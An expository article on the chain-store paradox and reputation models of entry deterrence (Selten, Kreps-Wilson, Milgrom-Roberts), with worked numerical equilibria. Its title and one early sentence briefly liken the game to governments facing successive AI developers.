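# The chain-store paradox and reputations for fighting: from price wars to states facing successive AI developers

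## Selten's game and why the threat to fight collapses

The chain-store paradox is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The question is whether an established party facing a series of challengers gains by punishing the first while the rest are watching. In the original story, a chain of shops has a branch in every town, and a local rival opens next door to one of them. The chain can accept the rival or start a price war that loses money for both. The war isn't worth fighting for that town alone, but it may deter people thinking of opening shops in the other towns. A government has much the same choice when one company after another, such as an AI developer, tests how firmly it will defend its rules.

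Selten (1974) showed in *The chain store paradox* that, under assumptions that look harmless, the chain should fight none of its twenty rivals, not even the first. The journal *Theory and Decision* published the working paper in 1978. Most people think the price war could be worth it, and Reinhard Selten, a German economist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on this kind of reasoning, did not believe he would follow his own proof if he had to play.

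### One entrant

The smallest version of the problem has two players. The incumbent is the long-lived one, here the chain store. The entrant is a challenger that either enters the incumbent's market or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent has two possible replies. It can fight, which imposes a loss on the entrant at a cost to itself, or it can acquiesce, which means accepting the entry and sharing the market. Three outcomes are possible:

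| Outcome | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Entrant enters, incumbent acquiesces | *b* | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Because *a* is greater than 1, the incumbent gains more from keeping one entrant out than it loses in one fight. Because *b* lies between 0 and 1, an entrant gains if the incumbent acquiesces and loses if the incumbent fights. The zeros are only reference points. An incumbent with a payoff of 0 may still make a profit from its share of the market, and an entrant with a payoff of 0 earns what its money would bring elsewhere.

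The standard test for a stable outcome is Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This game has two such equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the other, the incumbent's strategy is to fight any entry, and the entrant stays out. The second is an equilibrium because the entrant would get *b* − 1, a loss, by entering, while the incumbent already gets *a* and can't do better by changing its strategy. Planning to fight doesn't lower its payoff because the plan is never carried out.

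If the entrant enters anyway, the incumbent must choose between −1 from fighting and 0 from not fighting, and it will take 0. The threat to fight is therefore empty, and an entrant that can work this out will ignore it. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses this entry game as its example of an "incredible threat".

Selten had proposed a stricter test in 1965 to get rid of equilibria like this. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onward, including points that the players never expect to reach. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so that every threat would be worth carrying out if the moment came. "Fight any entry" fails at the moment just after entry. Only entry followed by acquiescence survives. (Selten remarked in his Nobel autobiography, which Econlib quotes in its profile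 of him, that he had not suspected in 1965 that people would cite the paper almost exclusively for this definition.)

In a game with a definite end, where every player sees every earlier move, you can find such an equilibrium by backward induction. This means working out the last move first, then the move before it given that answer, and so on back to the start. With one entrant this takes two steps. The incumbent would acquiesce to entry, so the entrant enters.

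### Twenty towns

An incumbent facing only one potential entrant has no later ones to deter by fighting. Selten's game adds them, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes it in full. A chain has one branch in each of twenty towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop or use their capital differently. When one enters, the chain responds either peacefully or aggressively, and everyone learns what happened before the next competitor decides. The chain wants to maximize its total profit across all twenty towns, each competitor cares only about its own profit, and the players cannot make agreements with one another.

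In Selten's figures, the chain earns 5 in a town where no competitor enters, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it fights a price war. A competitor gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain shares, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights. Shifting and rescaling these numbers gives the payoffs in the table above, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, without changing anyone's choices.

Fighting early can then earn the chain more than sharing in every town. Trockel imagines that the chain fights the first seven entrants, earning nothing, and that this persuades the next nine competitors to stay out. The chain earns 5 in each of those nine towns, for a total of 45, even if it earns nothing in the last four. Sharing in all twenty towns would earn it 40. If a single fight in the first town were enough to keep the other nineteen competitors out, the chain would make 95.

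Backward induction starts with the last town. After the twentieth town no competitors are left to deter, so the chain faces the same choice there as in the one-entrant game. It will acquiesce if the twentieth competitor enters, so that competitor will enter. What happened in the first nineteen towns doesn't change this, because those profits and losses are already fixed.

In the nineteenth town, fighting would lower the chain's payoff by 1 (in the rescaled payoffs), and its only possible benefit would be to deter the twentieth competitor. But that competitor will enter whatever the chain does, so the chain acquiesces, and the nineteenth competitor, who can follow this reasoning, enters too. In the eighteenth town, the chain cannot prevent either of the two later entries, so it gets −1 now and 0 later if it fights, and 0 now and 0 later if it acquiesces. The same reasoning applies to each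 earlier town, back to the first, where the chain acquiesces because fighting would not prevent entry in any of the other nineteen.

In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, therefore, all twenty competitors enter and the chain never starts a price war. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives an example of another Nash equilibrium, the pair "always fight" and "never enter", which would earn the chain its full monopoly profit in every town. This pair is not subgame-perfect, because the chain would not carry out its threat in the last town, and therefore would not carry it out in any earlier town either.

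Adding towns does not make the threat to fight credible. With two hundred towns, or two thousand, the chain store could gain more from deterrence, but the same proof still holds, with more steps.

### What the proof needs

The induction starts from the last entrant, so everyone must be able to identify that entrant. Every competitor must also be certain that the chain loses by fighting. Both facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

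A small example in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows how much depends on the "and so on". There are two entrants and three equally likely states of the world. In state X the incumbent fights automatically. In states Y and Z it is an ordinary incumbent that loses by fighting. The incumbent knows whether the state is X but cannot tell Y from Z. The first entrant always knows the exact state. The second entrant recognises Z but cannot tell X from Y. In the payoffs used here, *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.2.

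Suppose the state is Z. All three firms know that the incumbent would lose by fighting a single entrant, but the incumbent does not know that the second entrant knows this, because for all the incumbent can tell the state might be Y. If the first entrant comes in and the incumbent acquiesces, that reveals that the state is not X, so the second entrant also comes in and the incumbent's total is 0. Fighting costs the incumbent 1. The second entrant still comes in if the state is Z, but if it is Y, the second entrant cannot rule out an automatic fighter and stays out, which is worth 5 to the incumbent. The incumbent considers Y and Z equally likely, so its expected total from fighting is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. It would therefore fight, and the first entrant stays out, even though it knows that the incumbent is an ordinary one and the incumbent knows that it knows.

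Under full common knowledge, the chain's past behaviour cannot change what an entrant expects. Suppose the chain has fought in each of the first seven towns, which the proof rules out. The eighth competitor must still enter with complete confidence that the chain will acquiesce, and if it meets a price war, the ninth must be just as confident. As Milgrom and Roberts put it, repeatedly observing behaviour that the entrant expected never to see does nothing to shake its predictions. Many readers find this hard to accept, because the eighth competitor has to treat seven price wars as accidents with no bearing on the chain's next decision. A competitor with its own savings at stake may reasonably wonder whether it has misunderstood something.

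Trockel tried to make room for that competitor while keeping the payoffs certain. In his version, the chain settles its reply in each town before it learns whether the competitor has entered. He argued that this is the same decision in a different order, because the reply only matters if the competitor enters. The competitor must now guess which reply the chain has chosen, and after seven price wars it can reasonably believe the chain has chosen to fight. Deterrence then becomes an equilibrium that passes the corresponding test for games in which players cannot see every move. But a real chain sees the new shop, knows what a price war will cost, and can change its mind. Trockel's reordering removes the choice after entry, which is where the threat was empty, so it is hard to accept that he has left Selten's problem unchanged.

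### Selten's preference for deterrence

Selten used the word "paradox" for a clash between a valid proof and what sensible people would do, not for a contradiction within the theory. He called the backward argument the induction theory. In the common-sense alternative, which he called the deterrence theory, the chain fights early entrants to frighten off later ones. He granted that only the induction theory was correct as game theory. But in a passage that appears in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013), he called the deterrence theory "much more convincing" and said that he would follow it himself in the chain's place and had yet to meet anyone who would do otherwise.

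*A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), a paper on a related game, quotes Selten's impression that mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He based this on conversations with colleagues who had no money at stake, so it is evidence that many people who understood the proof were uncomfortable with it, but not that the chain would profit by ignoring it.

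Selten explained this by distinguishing three levels of human decision-making. At the level of routine, a person does without conscious effort what has worked in similar situations. At the level of imagination, the person pictures how events might unfold after each choice and prefers the choice with the more attractive scenario. At the level of reasoning, the person makes explicit assumptions and works out what follows from them. The person may reach different conclusions at different levels and then has to choose among them. They may not choose the conclusion they reached by reasoning, since reasoning takes effort and can go wrong, and they may have learned from experience to distrust long chains of inference.

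According to the theory, the chain-store manager can work out the induction by reasoning, but also imagines a scene in which two or three rivals get hurt and the others lose interest. That scene is vivid, and nothing in ordinary business life contradicts it. The induction is much harder to picture because it is a chain of twenty nested suppositions. The steps about the last few towns are easy enough, though, so the manager may well see that a price war in the nineteenth or twentieth town would be pointless. The store therefore fights early and gives way near the end.

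This is a plausible account of why someone might understand the proof and disregard it. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the entrants. If all twenty follow the induction, fighting only loses the chain money. If they also go by what they can picture, an incumbent that fights early may make more money than one that follows the induction. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued more generally that a player should assign probabilities to what the others will actually do later in the game and choose accordingly, rather than assume that they will all play the equilibrium. On that view the chain has to forecast its rivals' behaviour, and it cannot derive that forecast from a theorem.

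Selten warns in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* that the chain and its competitors are a convenient way of describing a game and that nobody should mistake them for a model of a real situation.

### A stream of entrants with no end

The easiest assumption to drop is that the incumbent knows which entrant will be the last. Few real incumbents do, and without that knowledge the backward induction cannot start.

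Milgrom and Roberts work out this case in an appendix, keeping every payoff known to everyone. Let the incumbent follow a simple rule: fight every entry as long as it has never acquiesced, and acquiesce always once it has done so even once. Let the entrants stay out as long as the incumbent has never acquiesced, and enter always after that. To see whether the incumbent would really fight, suppose an entrant comes in. If the incumbent acquiesces it gets 0 now and, since everyone enters from then on, 0 for ever. If it fights it loses 1 now and collects *a* from each later entrant that stays away. Write β for the incumbent's discount factor per entrant, that is, how much a unit of profit from the next entrant is worth to it today. The later gains add up to

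*a*β + *a*β² + *a*β³ + … = *a*β / (1 − β),

and fighting pays when this sum is at least 1, which works out as β ≥ 1 / (1 + *a*).

This condition is easy to meet. With Selten's figures, where *a* is 1.5, the incumbent only has to value profit from the next entrant at least 40 per cent as much as profit today. Since *a* is always above 1, a discount factor of one half is enough in every version of the game. The threat is no longer empty, because an incumbent that failed to carry it out would lose future profit that it values.

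The stream does not have to be infinite. Rasmussen points out that a constant chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as discounting, because however long the game has lasted, the future looks the same as it did at the start. Suppose an incumbent does not discount future profit and each entrant has an even chance of being the last. With Selten's payoffs, fighting is worthwhile for this incumbent even though it expects only one more challenger on average, while an incumbent that knows it will face exactly nineteen more cannot credibly threaten any of them. The threat can work only if there is no date after which everyone knows no challenger can come. If there is such a date, the induction can start there and the threat collapses, even if the series might stop earlier at an unknown moment.

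So the paradox disappears for an incumbent with an open future, but the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. "Never fight, always enter" is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game, because if every entrant will come in regardless of what it has seen, the incumbent gains nothing by fighting. Between total deterrence and none, Milgrom and Roberts find uncountably many further equilibria. In one family of these, everyone expects the incumbent to give way in certain towns, say every tenth, and to fight in all the others. A sufficiently patient incumbent will follow this pattern, because departing from it in either direction would destroy its reputation. Nothing in the mathematics favours one pattern over another, so an incumbent that starts a price war in the hope of deterring all entry may find that its rivals are playing a different equilibrium.

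Equilibria of this kind also make actual price wars hard to explain. In the ones Milgrom and Roberts consider, nobody randomises, so entrants know exactly when the incumbent would fight. They stay out of those towns, and no fight ever takes place. For both reasons, Milgrom and Roberts put the last entrant back and instead dropped the assumption that entrants are completely certain what kind of incumbent they are facing.

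## How a small doubt makes fighting rational: Kreps and Wilson

Rosenthal had challenged that certainty in 1981, with a question he put to the people around him. You can take a fixed sum of money or leave the decision to an anonymous stranger, who can either give you a million dollars and get one dollar themselves, or leave you both with nothing. Anyone who prefers a dollar to nothing will give you the million, so in theory you should refuse every smaller sum. But people told Rosenthal they would settle for less than a million, even after he assured them the stranger was very sensible. He concluded that players can never predict one another's moves with certainty.

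A small doubt of this kind can upset the backward induction. If the twentieth competitor thinks the chain might fight, perhaps by mistake or because its manager never worked through the proof, entering looks slightly less attractive. The chain then has some chance of deterring the twentieth competitor by fighting the nineteenth. That makes fighting the nineteenth less wasteful, so the nineteenth competitor has more reason to expect a fight than the twentieth. The doubt can grow quickly as the reasoning moves back towards the first town. Rosenthal argued that a large share of the competitors would stay out under many ways of estimating the chance of a fight, but he had no theory of where those estimates come from.

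Rosenthal insisted that the entrants' doubt should be about what the incumbent will do, not about its payoffs. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the Stanford economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson made the entrants unsure of the payoffs instead, which let them derive the entrants' expectations rather than assume them. They observed that real entrants can't be certain what a price war would cost the incumbent, or whether its owner enjoys being tough.

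### Weak and strong incumbents

Kreps and Wilson's model has two kinds of incumbent. A weak incumbent has the payoffs from Selten's game, so it would lose by fighting a single entrant and fights only for the effect on later ones. A strong incumbent prefers to fight even when no later entrant will see it.

| Outcome | Weak incumbent's payoff | Strong incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | *a* | *a* |
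| Entrant enters, incumbent acquiesces | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

The strong incumbent may have unusually low costs. It may also be irrational, or have motives that the model leaves out, as Wilson (1987) pointed out in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*. The entrants' payoffs are the same as before.

The incumbent knows which kind it is, and its kind is the same in every market. The entrants initially believe it is strong with probability *q* (Kreps and Wilson write δ), and each sees what happened in all earlier markets. The incumbent's reputation is the probability that the entrants currently assign to its being strong.

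Entrants revise their estimate of the probability that the incumbent is strong by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. Imagine 100 incumbents, of which 10 are strong and 90 weak. All 10 strong ones fight an entrant, and so do a third of the weak ones, which makes 30. An entrant that sees a fight knows the incumbent is one of these 40, so its belief that the incumbent is strong rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. If the incumbent acquiesces, it must be one of the other 60, all of them weak, and the belief falls to zero.

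Subgame perfection isn't enough for a game like this, because an entrant that doesn't know which kind of incumbent it faces can't evaluate the rest of the game without beliefs about the incumbent. Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed a replacement in *Sequential Equilibria*. In a sequential equilibrium, players have beliefs about what has happened so far, and every decision must be the best one for the rest of the game given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. Players must use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from observed play wherever the rule applies.

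Bayes' rule gives no answer after a move that had zero probability, because it would require dividing by zero. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that the definition handles these cases by giving every possible move a small probability, calculating the resulting beliefs, and taking their limit as the players' strategies approach the equilibrium ones. This still leaves some freedom in what entrants may believe after such a move.

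### Why a weak incumbent has to bluff

Kreps and Wilson illustrate their result with *b* = 1/2 and *q* = 0.1. Suppose also that there are ten entrants (*N* = 10) and *a* = 2. Each entrant gains 0.5 if it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, and loses 0.5 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent earns 2 in every market where the entrant stays out.

The weak incumbent can't acquiesce every time, as it did in Selten's game. If the entrants expected that, they would take any fight as proof of strength. Wolitzky (2024) uses this point in the lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* to show why the old equilibrium breaks down. A weak incumbent that fought the first entrant would lose 1 but frighten off the other nine, which is worth 18. It would therefore fight, contrary to what the entrants expected.

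A weak incumbent can't fight every time either, because it would lose 1 by fighting the last entrant and gain nothing in return. The last entrant knows this, so it expects only a strong incumbent to fight. If it believes the incumbent is strong with probability *p*, it expects to gain *b* − *p* by entering, so it enters if *p* is below *b*.

Suppose *p* is still below *b* in the second-to-last market. If a weak incumbent were certain to fight there, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight. Its belief would stay at *p*, it would enter anyway, and the incumbent would gain nothing by fighting. If a weak incumbent never fought there, a fight would prove the incumbent strong and keep the last entrant out, so a weak incumbent would want to fight. A weak incumbent must therefore fight some of the time, just often enough for a fight to raise the last entrant's belief to *b*, where that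 entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out.

By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is *p* divided by the overall chance of a fight, counting both kinds of incumbent. For the new belief to be *b*, the overall chance must be *p*/*b*. The current entrant comes in if this chance is below *b*, that is, if *p* is below *b*². With three entrants left, a fight has to raise the belief to *b*², so by the same calculation the entrant comes in if *p* is below *b*³. Each additional entrant multiplies the threshold for *p* by *b*.

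### The full equilibrium

When *n* entrants are left, including the one deciding, that entrant stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is below it. If *p* equals *b*ⁿ, the entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*.

A strong incumbent always fights, since this is better for it now and never attracts more entrants later. A weak incumbent acquiesces to the last entrant. Before that, it fights for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise it fights with probability

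*p*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹).

If an entrant stays out, nobody learns anything and the belief remains at *p*. After a fight, the belief becomes the larger of *b*ⁿ⁻¹ and *p*. If the incumbent acquiesces once, the belief falls to zero and stays there. Everyone enters from then on, and a weak incumbent accepts them all, as in Selten's proof.

The probability 1/*a* makes a weak incumbent indifferent between fighting and acquiescing, which it must be to randomise. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 and deterring the next entrant raises it by *a*, so that entrant must stay out with probability 1/*a*.

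### Ten entrants, from first to last

| Entrants left | Belief needed to deter (*b*ⁿ) | Actual belief | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight | What the entrant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.03 or less | 0.1 | certain | stays out |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 7/9 | stays out |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 1/3 | enters |
| 2, after a fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 | enters half the time |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | enters half the time |
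| 1, after a fight and then no entry | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | enters |

The first entrant believes the incumbent is weak with probability 0.9, but it stays out because even a weak incumbent would fight. If the entrant came in anyway and a weak incumbent acquiesced, the other nine would enter too and the incumbent would finish with 0. If the incumbent fought, it would lose 1, but the next six entrants would stay away, for a total of 12 − 1 = 11.

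The next entrants reason in the same way, and the first seven all stay out. The seventh, with three more entrants after it, would no longer be certain to face a fight. A weak incumbent would fight it with probability 7/9, so the overall chance of a fight, counting strong incumbents, is 0.8. The entrant would expect to lose 0.3 by entering. The believed probability that the incumbent is strong stays at 0.1 through all seven markets, because an incumbent that meets no entrant cannot show which kind it is.

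The third entrant from the end enters. A weak incumbent fights it with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 and the entrant expects to gain 0.1. If the incumbent acquiesces, everyone knows that it is weak, and the last two entrants come in unopposed. If it fights, the belief rises from 0.1 to 0.25, as in the example of the 100 incumbents.

At a belief of 0.25, the second-last entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out half the time. If it stays out, the incumbent earns 2 but its reputation is unchanged. The last entrant then enters, because the belief is still below the 0.5 that would make it indifferent, and a weak incumbent acquiesces. If the second-last entrant enters, a weak incumbent again fights with probability 1/3. A second fight raises the belief to 0.5, so the last entrant is indifferent and stays out half the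 time. If it enters, a weak incumbent acquiesces.

A weak incumbent expects to earn 14 in total. It earns 2 in each of the seven quiet markets and averages 0 over the last three, because each fight loses it 1 but gives it an even chance of earning 2 in the next market. If everyone knew from the start that it was weak, its total would be 0. A strong incumbent expects 15.5, only 1.5 more than a weak incumbent gets by imitating it.

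The imitation costs very little, because a weak incumbent seldom has to fight. Two times out of three it acquiesces to the first entrant that comes in and never fights. It fights twice in only one game out of 18, and it averages about 0.4 fights over the ten markets. The entrants stay away because of price wars that would happen if they came in, which makes the theory hard to test against history. A market with no price wars might have an incumbent with a fearsome reputation, or it might be a market that nobody wants to enter.

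The last few markets are the least convincing part of the equilibrium. Both sides have to randomise at exactly the right odds, although each is indifferent when it does so and has no reason to choose those odds. The entrant's even chance of staying out, for example, serves only to keep the incumbent indifferent. We shouldn't expect real companies to follow this pattern closely, but the broader prediction of a long quiet period with trouble near the end doesn't require anyone to distinguish odds of 1/3 from 0.4.

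### How much doubt is enough

Suppose the entrants think there is only a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent is strong, and *b* is still 1/2. An entrant then stays out whenever at least ten are left, including itself, because (1/2)¹⁰ is just below 0.001. With a hundred entrants, the first 91 stay out. A weak incumbent expects to earn 182 out of a possible 200, even though each of those entrants is 99.9 per cent sure that it is weak.

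Kreps and Wilson explain why the doubt can be so small. An entrant comes in only if it expects the incumbent to acquiesce with probability at least 1 − *b*. Since only a weak incumbent acquiesces, an incumbent that fights such an entry multiplies entrants' belief that it is strong by at least 1/*b*, which is 2 in this example. A belief of 0.001 can double only nine times without exceeding 1. Entrants can therefore take the risk in only a few markets, and these come at the end, where a weak incumbent has little left to protect.

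The number of exposed markets depends on *q* and *b* but not on the length of the queue. If *q* falls to one in a million, the last nineteen markets are exposed instead of the last nine. Wolitzky notes that these markets matter less as the queue gets longer, and the incumbent's average payoff approaches *a*, the same as if nobody ever entered. If *q* is exactly zero, the average payoff remains 0 however many entrants there are. This jump explains why Selten's result seemed so strange. In his game even a hundred fights could not change an entrant's mind, because repeated doubling makes a belief large only if it starts above zero.

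However, a small doubt deters entrants only if the incumbent faces many of them. With ten entrants and *q* = 0.001, only the first is certain to stay out, and a weak incumbent expects 2 instead of 14. The entrants' possible gains also matter. If *b* is 0.9, an entrant gains nine times as much from acquiescence as it loses in a fight, and even with *q* back at 0.1, none of the last 21 entrants is certain to stay out. If the incumbent faced only ten entrants, the initial doubt would deter none of them, and a weak incumbent would expect 0.

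By contrast, the size of *a* does not affect how many entrants stay out for certain, as long as it is above 1. An incumbent with much to protect is certain to deter no more entrants than one with just enough at stake to make a fight worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson find that even when *a* is below 1, the early entrants in a long enough queue stay out, although play near the end becomes more complicated.

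It doesn't matter either whether the incumbent faces many entrants or the same one again and again, provided that it knows the entrant's payoffs. (If both sides are in doubt about each other, the game can turn into a war of attrition.)

Other economists had asked what an incumbent could do beforehand to make fighting its best response when an entrant arrives, such as building spare capacity so that it can flood the market cheaply. Kreps and Wilson argue that in a repeated game, an incumbent may not have to go that far. It must be able to fight, and its preparations may help by making entrants think fighting is more likely to be profitable for it, even if it isn't.

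### Impatient incumbents

So far, the incumbent has valued profit from every market equally. Kreps and Wilson also consider an incumbent with a discount factor of β per entrant. If β is above 1/*a*, the equilibrium barely changes. Deterring the next entrant is worth only *a*β when the incumbent fights, so a wavering entrant must stay out with probability 1/(*a*β) instead of 1/*a*.

If β is below 1/(1 + *a*), a weak incumbent yields at once. The threshold is the same as in the game with no last entrant, for the same reason. Entrants then come in whenever *p* is below *b*. In the ten-entrant example, the first would enter, and the incumbent's reply would show which kind it was. A strong incumbent would fight and deter the other nine, while a weak one would give in and all nine would enter.

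Between the two thresholds, keeping out one later entrant isn't worth a fight, but keeping out several may be. Early entrants still stay out if the queue is long enough, and the last part of the game again becomes more complicated.

With *a* = 2, the lower threshold is 1/3, so only a very impatient incumbent would give up on deterrence altogether. But β discounts profits over the wait until the next challenger, which may be much longer than a year. An incumbent that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's has a β of 0.9 if one challenger comes each year. If one comes every eleven years, β is only 0.31, and a weak incumbent with the same yearly discount rate would yield to the first challenger.

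### How entrants interpret a fight

The game can have other sequential equilibria. In an example Kreps and Wilson give, with two entrants, *b* = 1/2 and *q* = 2/3, even a strong incumbent acquiesces to the first entrant, because the second would treat fighting as a sign of weakness. The second entrant keeps its belief that the incumbent is strong at 2/3 and stays out if the incumbent acquiesces, but lowers it to 1/4 and enters if the incumbent fights. With *a* = 2, a strong incumbent loses 1 by acquiescing and then earns 2 when the second entrant stays out, which is better than the 0 it would get by fighting both.

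The second entrant's reaction is consistent with Bayes' rule, though it looks absurd. Neither kind of incumbent fights the first entrant in this equilibrium, so the rule doesn't determine what the second entrant should infer from a fight.

Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring "plausible" beliefs. Beliefs are plausible if, with the rest of the history unchanged, the incumbent's having fought in a market rather than acquiesced never makes entrants think it less likely to be strong. Kreps and Wilson show that under this condition all sequential equilibria lead to the same behaviour in the game as actually played, except in borderline cases where *q* equals a power of *b*.

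The condition is reasonable in this model, since a strong incumbent gains by fighting an entrant and a weak one loses. But it is still an assumption about the entrants, and the incumbent can't make it true by being consistent. Entrants who took an expensive price war as a sign of panic would not respond as the theorem describes.

The incumbent also can't rebuild its reputation after acquiescing, because entrants ignore any later fights. Kreps and Wilson call this choice of beliefs somewhat arbitrary, because entrants could give later fights some weight, though not much, without upsetting the equilibrium. If a weak incumbent that had already acquiesced could raise entrants' belief that it was strong above 1/2 by fighting the second-last entrant, it would always do so, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

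### Where the initial doubt comes from

The theorem depends on what the entrants are unsure about. Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the incumbent always acquiesces would change nothing. Only a chance that it likes to fight protects the incumbent. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough, and that "nothing in the theory of games" would help with the choice. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a result of this kind in 1986 for games in which all players are long-lived and move simultaneously.

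This weakens Kreps and Wilson's criticism of Rosenthal. They objected that his method relied on ad hoc guesses about how entrants would behave, but conceded that their own relied on ad hoc assumptions about what entrants know. Their method still has an advantage, because once someone specifies the initial doubt, everything else follows and others can check it, whereas Rosenthal needed a separate estimate for every move.

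Trockel objected that they had solved a different problem. Selten had asked what rational players should do when they are certain of the payoffs, and adding doubt doesn't answer that question. Trockel agreed that uncertainty is often the more realistic assumption, and thought that nobody modelling market entry needed to worry about the paradox any more. He is right about Selten's question, but an actual incumbent's decision depends on whether its challengers are completely certain, and they hardly ever are.

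It is less clear how far the result carries over from companies to governments. Wilson wrote his 1987 paper for a National Research Council workshop on deterrence, part of a project on preventing nuclear war, and told his audience he doubted that predictions about markets would hold in politics. He thought economic examples were still useful for refuting general claims, but warned that opponents in a policy dispute could build models to justify nearly any prediction. On that view, the chain-store model with doubt refutes the claim that a rational incumbent never fights for its reputation. It can't show that a particular government should fight, because that depends on whether its challengers really think it might be strong, and the model assumes they do.

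Kreps and Wilson admitted that their model made reputation very easy to destroy, but thought this was part of what made reputation so powerful. They were less worried that the model had only two kinds of incumbent, because Milgrom and Roberts, in a companion article in the same issue of the journal, had found similar effects with a continuous range of kinds.

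## Rules of behaviour, varied entrants and rarely used threats: Milgrom and Roberts

Kreps and Wilson's entrants suspect that the incumbent may profit from a price war. Many economists of the time doubted that any incumbent could. John McGee and others argued that a price war is costly, that a rival who knows it is temporary will wait for it to end, and that raising prices afterwards attracts new rivals. Milgrom and Roberts built this objection into their model. Every profit-maximising incumbent in the model is weak, meaning that it loses by fighting a single entrant, but such incumbents still fight.

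In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the incumbent fights because the entrants see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule instead of weighing up profits. The rule could be to fight every entrant or to acquiesce to every entrant. According to Trockel, the entrants in Kreps and Wilson's model are unsure of the incumbent's payoffs, while those in Milgrom and Roberts's are unsure which moves it has available.

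Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why a sensible entrant might believe that an incumbent would fight automatically. The incumbent may have bound itself to fight before the game began, or it may be playing a larger game in which fighting here makes sense. A company is also a group of people with different aims, so its decisions may not serve any single goal. Or its managers may assume that rivals expect the past to repeat itself, in which case they would fight early entrants without working out any equilibrium.

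The firms also differ. Only some incumbents can fight cheaply, and entrants differ in what their money would earn elsewhere, so each has its own value of *b*, the gain from entering if the incumbent acquiesces. An entrant with *b* above 1 cannot be deterred, because it gains from entering even if the incumbent is certain to fight. Each firm knows its own figure but only the distribution of the others'. Fighting only has to push an entrant's return below what it could earn elsewhere, not drive it out of business.

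### The equilibrium in words

As in Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak incumbent never fights the last entrant and, if it acquiesces even once, earns 0 from then on.

A weak incumbent facing an earlier entrant therefore compares the 0 it gets by acquiescing with the later profit a fight would protect minus the cost of the fight. For any number of remaining entrants, a weak incumbent fights only if its cost of fighting is below a cut-off. The cut-off falls as fewer entrants remain.

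After a fight, the entrants have two reasons to expect another. They now think the incumbent is more likely to be an automatic fighter, and they know that if it is weak, it loses fairly little by fighting. When many entrants remain, the cut-off hardly moves from one to the next, so an incumbent that fought the last challenger will almost certainly fight the next.

No player has to randomise in this equilibrium, which removes the least convincing feature of Kreps and Wilson's. An incumbent knows its own cost and an entrant knows its own prospects, so each has a definite best move. Others find the move unpredictable only because they don't know those figures. This is also the only sequential equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts need no extra condition on beliefs to show this, because an automatic fighter can't acquiesce and so entrants can never take acquiescence as a sign of strength.

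### The equilibrium in symbols

Let the incumbent's gain from one deterred entry be 1, and let *c* be its cost of a fight. (In the earlier notation, *c* is 1/*a*.) Let ε be the ratio of automatic fighters to weak incumbents, so ε = 0.1 means one automatic fighter for every ten weak incumbents. Suppose for now that no incumbent follows the rule of always acquiescing.

Now line up the weak incumbents from the costliest fighter to the cheapest. Let *x*ₙ be the share of them that would acquiesce when *n* entrants are left, counting from the costly end. Since none of them fights the last entrant, *x*₁ = 1. Let *x* be the share that earlier fights have already ruled out, which is 0 if there have been none. If the incumbent has never acquiesced, the next entrant expects a fight with probability

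(ε + 1 − *x*ₙ) / (ε + 1 − *x*)

when *x* is below *x*ₙ, and with certainty otherwise. It enters if its own *b* is greater than this probability.

An incumbent exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between fighting and not fighting, because its cost of fighting, *c*, equals β times the profit it expects from the remaining *n* − 1 entrants, given what they will believe after the fight. This condition determines *x*₂ from *x*₁, then *x*₃ from *x*₂, and so on. If even the incumbent with the highest cost of fighting would gain by it, *x*ₙ is 0.

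For illustration, suppose that *c* is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and *b* evenly between 0 and 1, that ε = 0.1, and that the incumbent doesn't discount later profits. The equilibrium is then:

| Entrants left | Highest cost at which a weak incumbent fights | Share of weak incumbents that fight | Chance of entry, if nobody has entered yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 1.5 (all of them) | 100% | 0% |
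| 6 | 1.33 | 83% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 61% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 40% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 22% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 7% | 84% |
| 1 | none fight | 0% | 91% |

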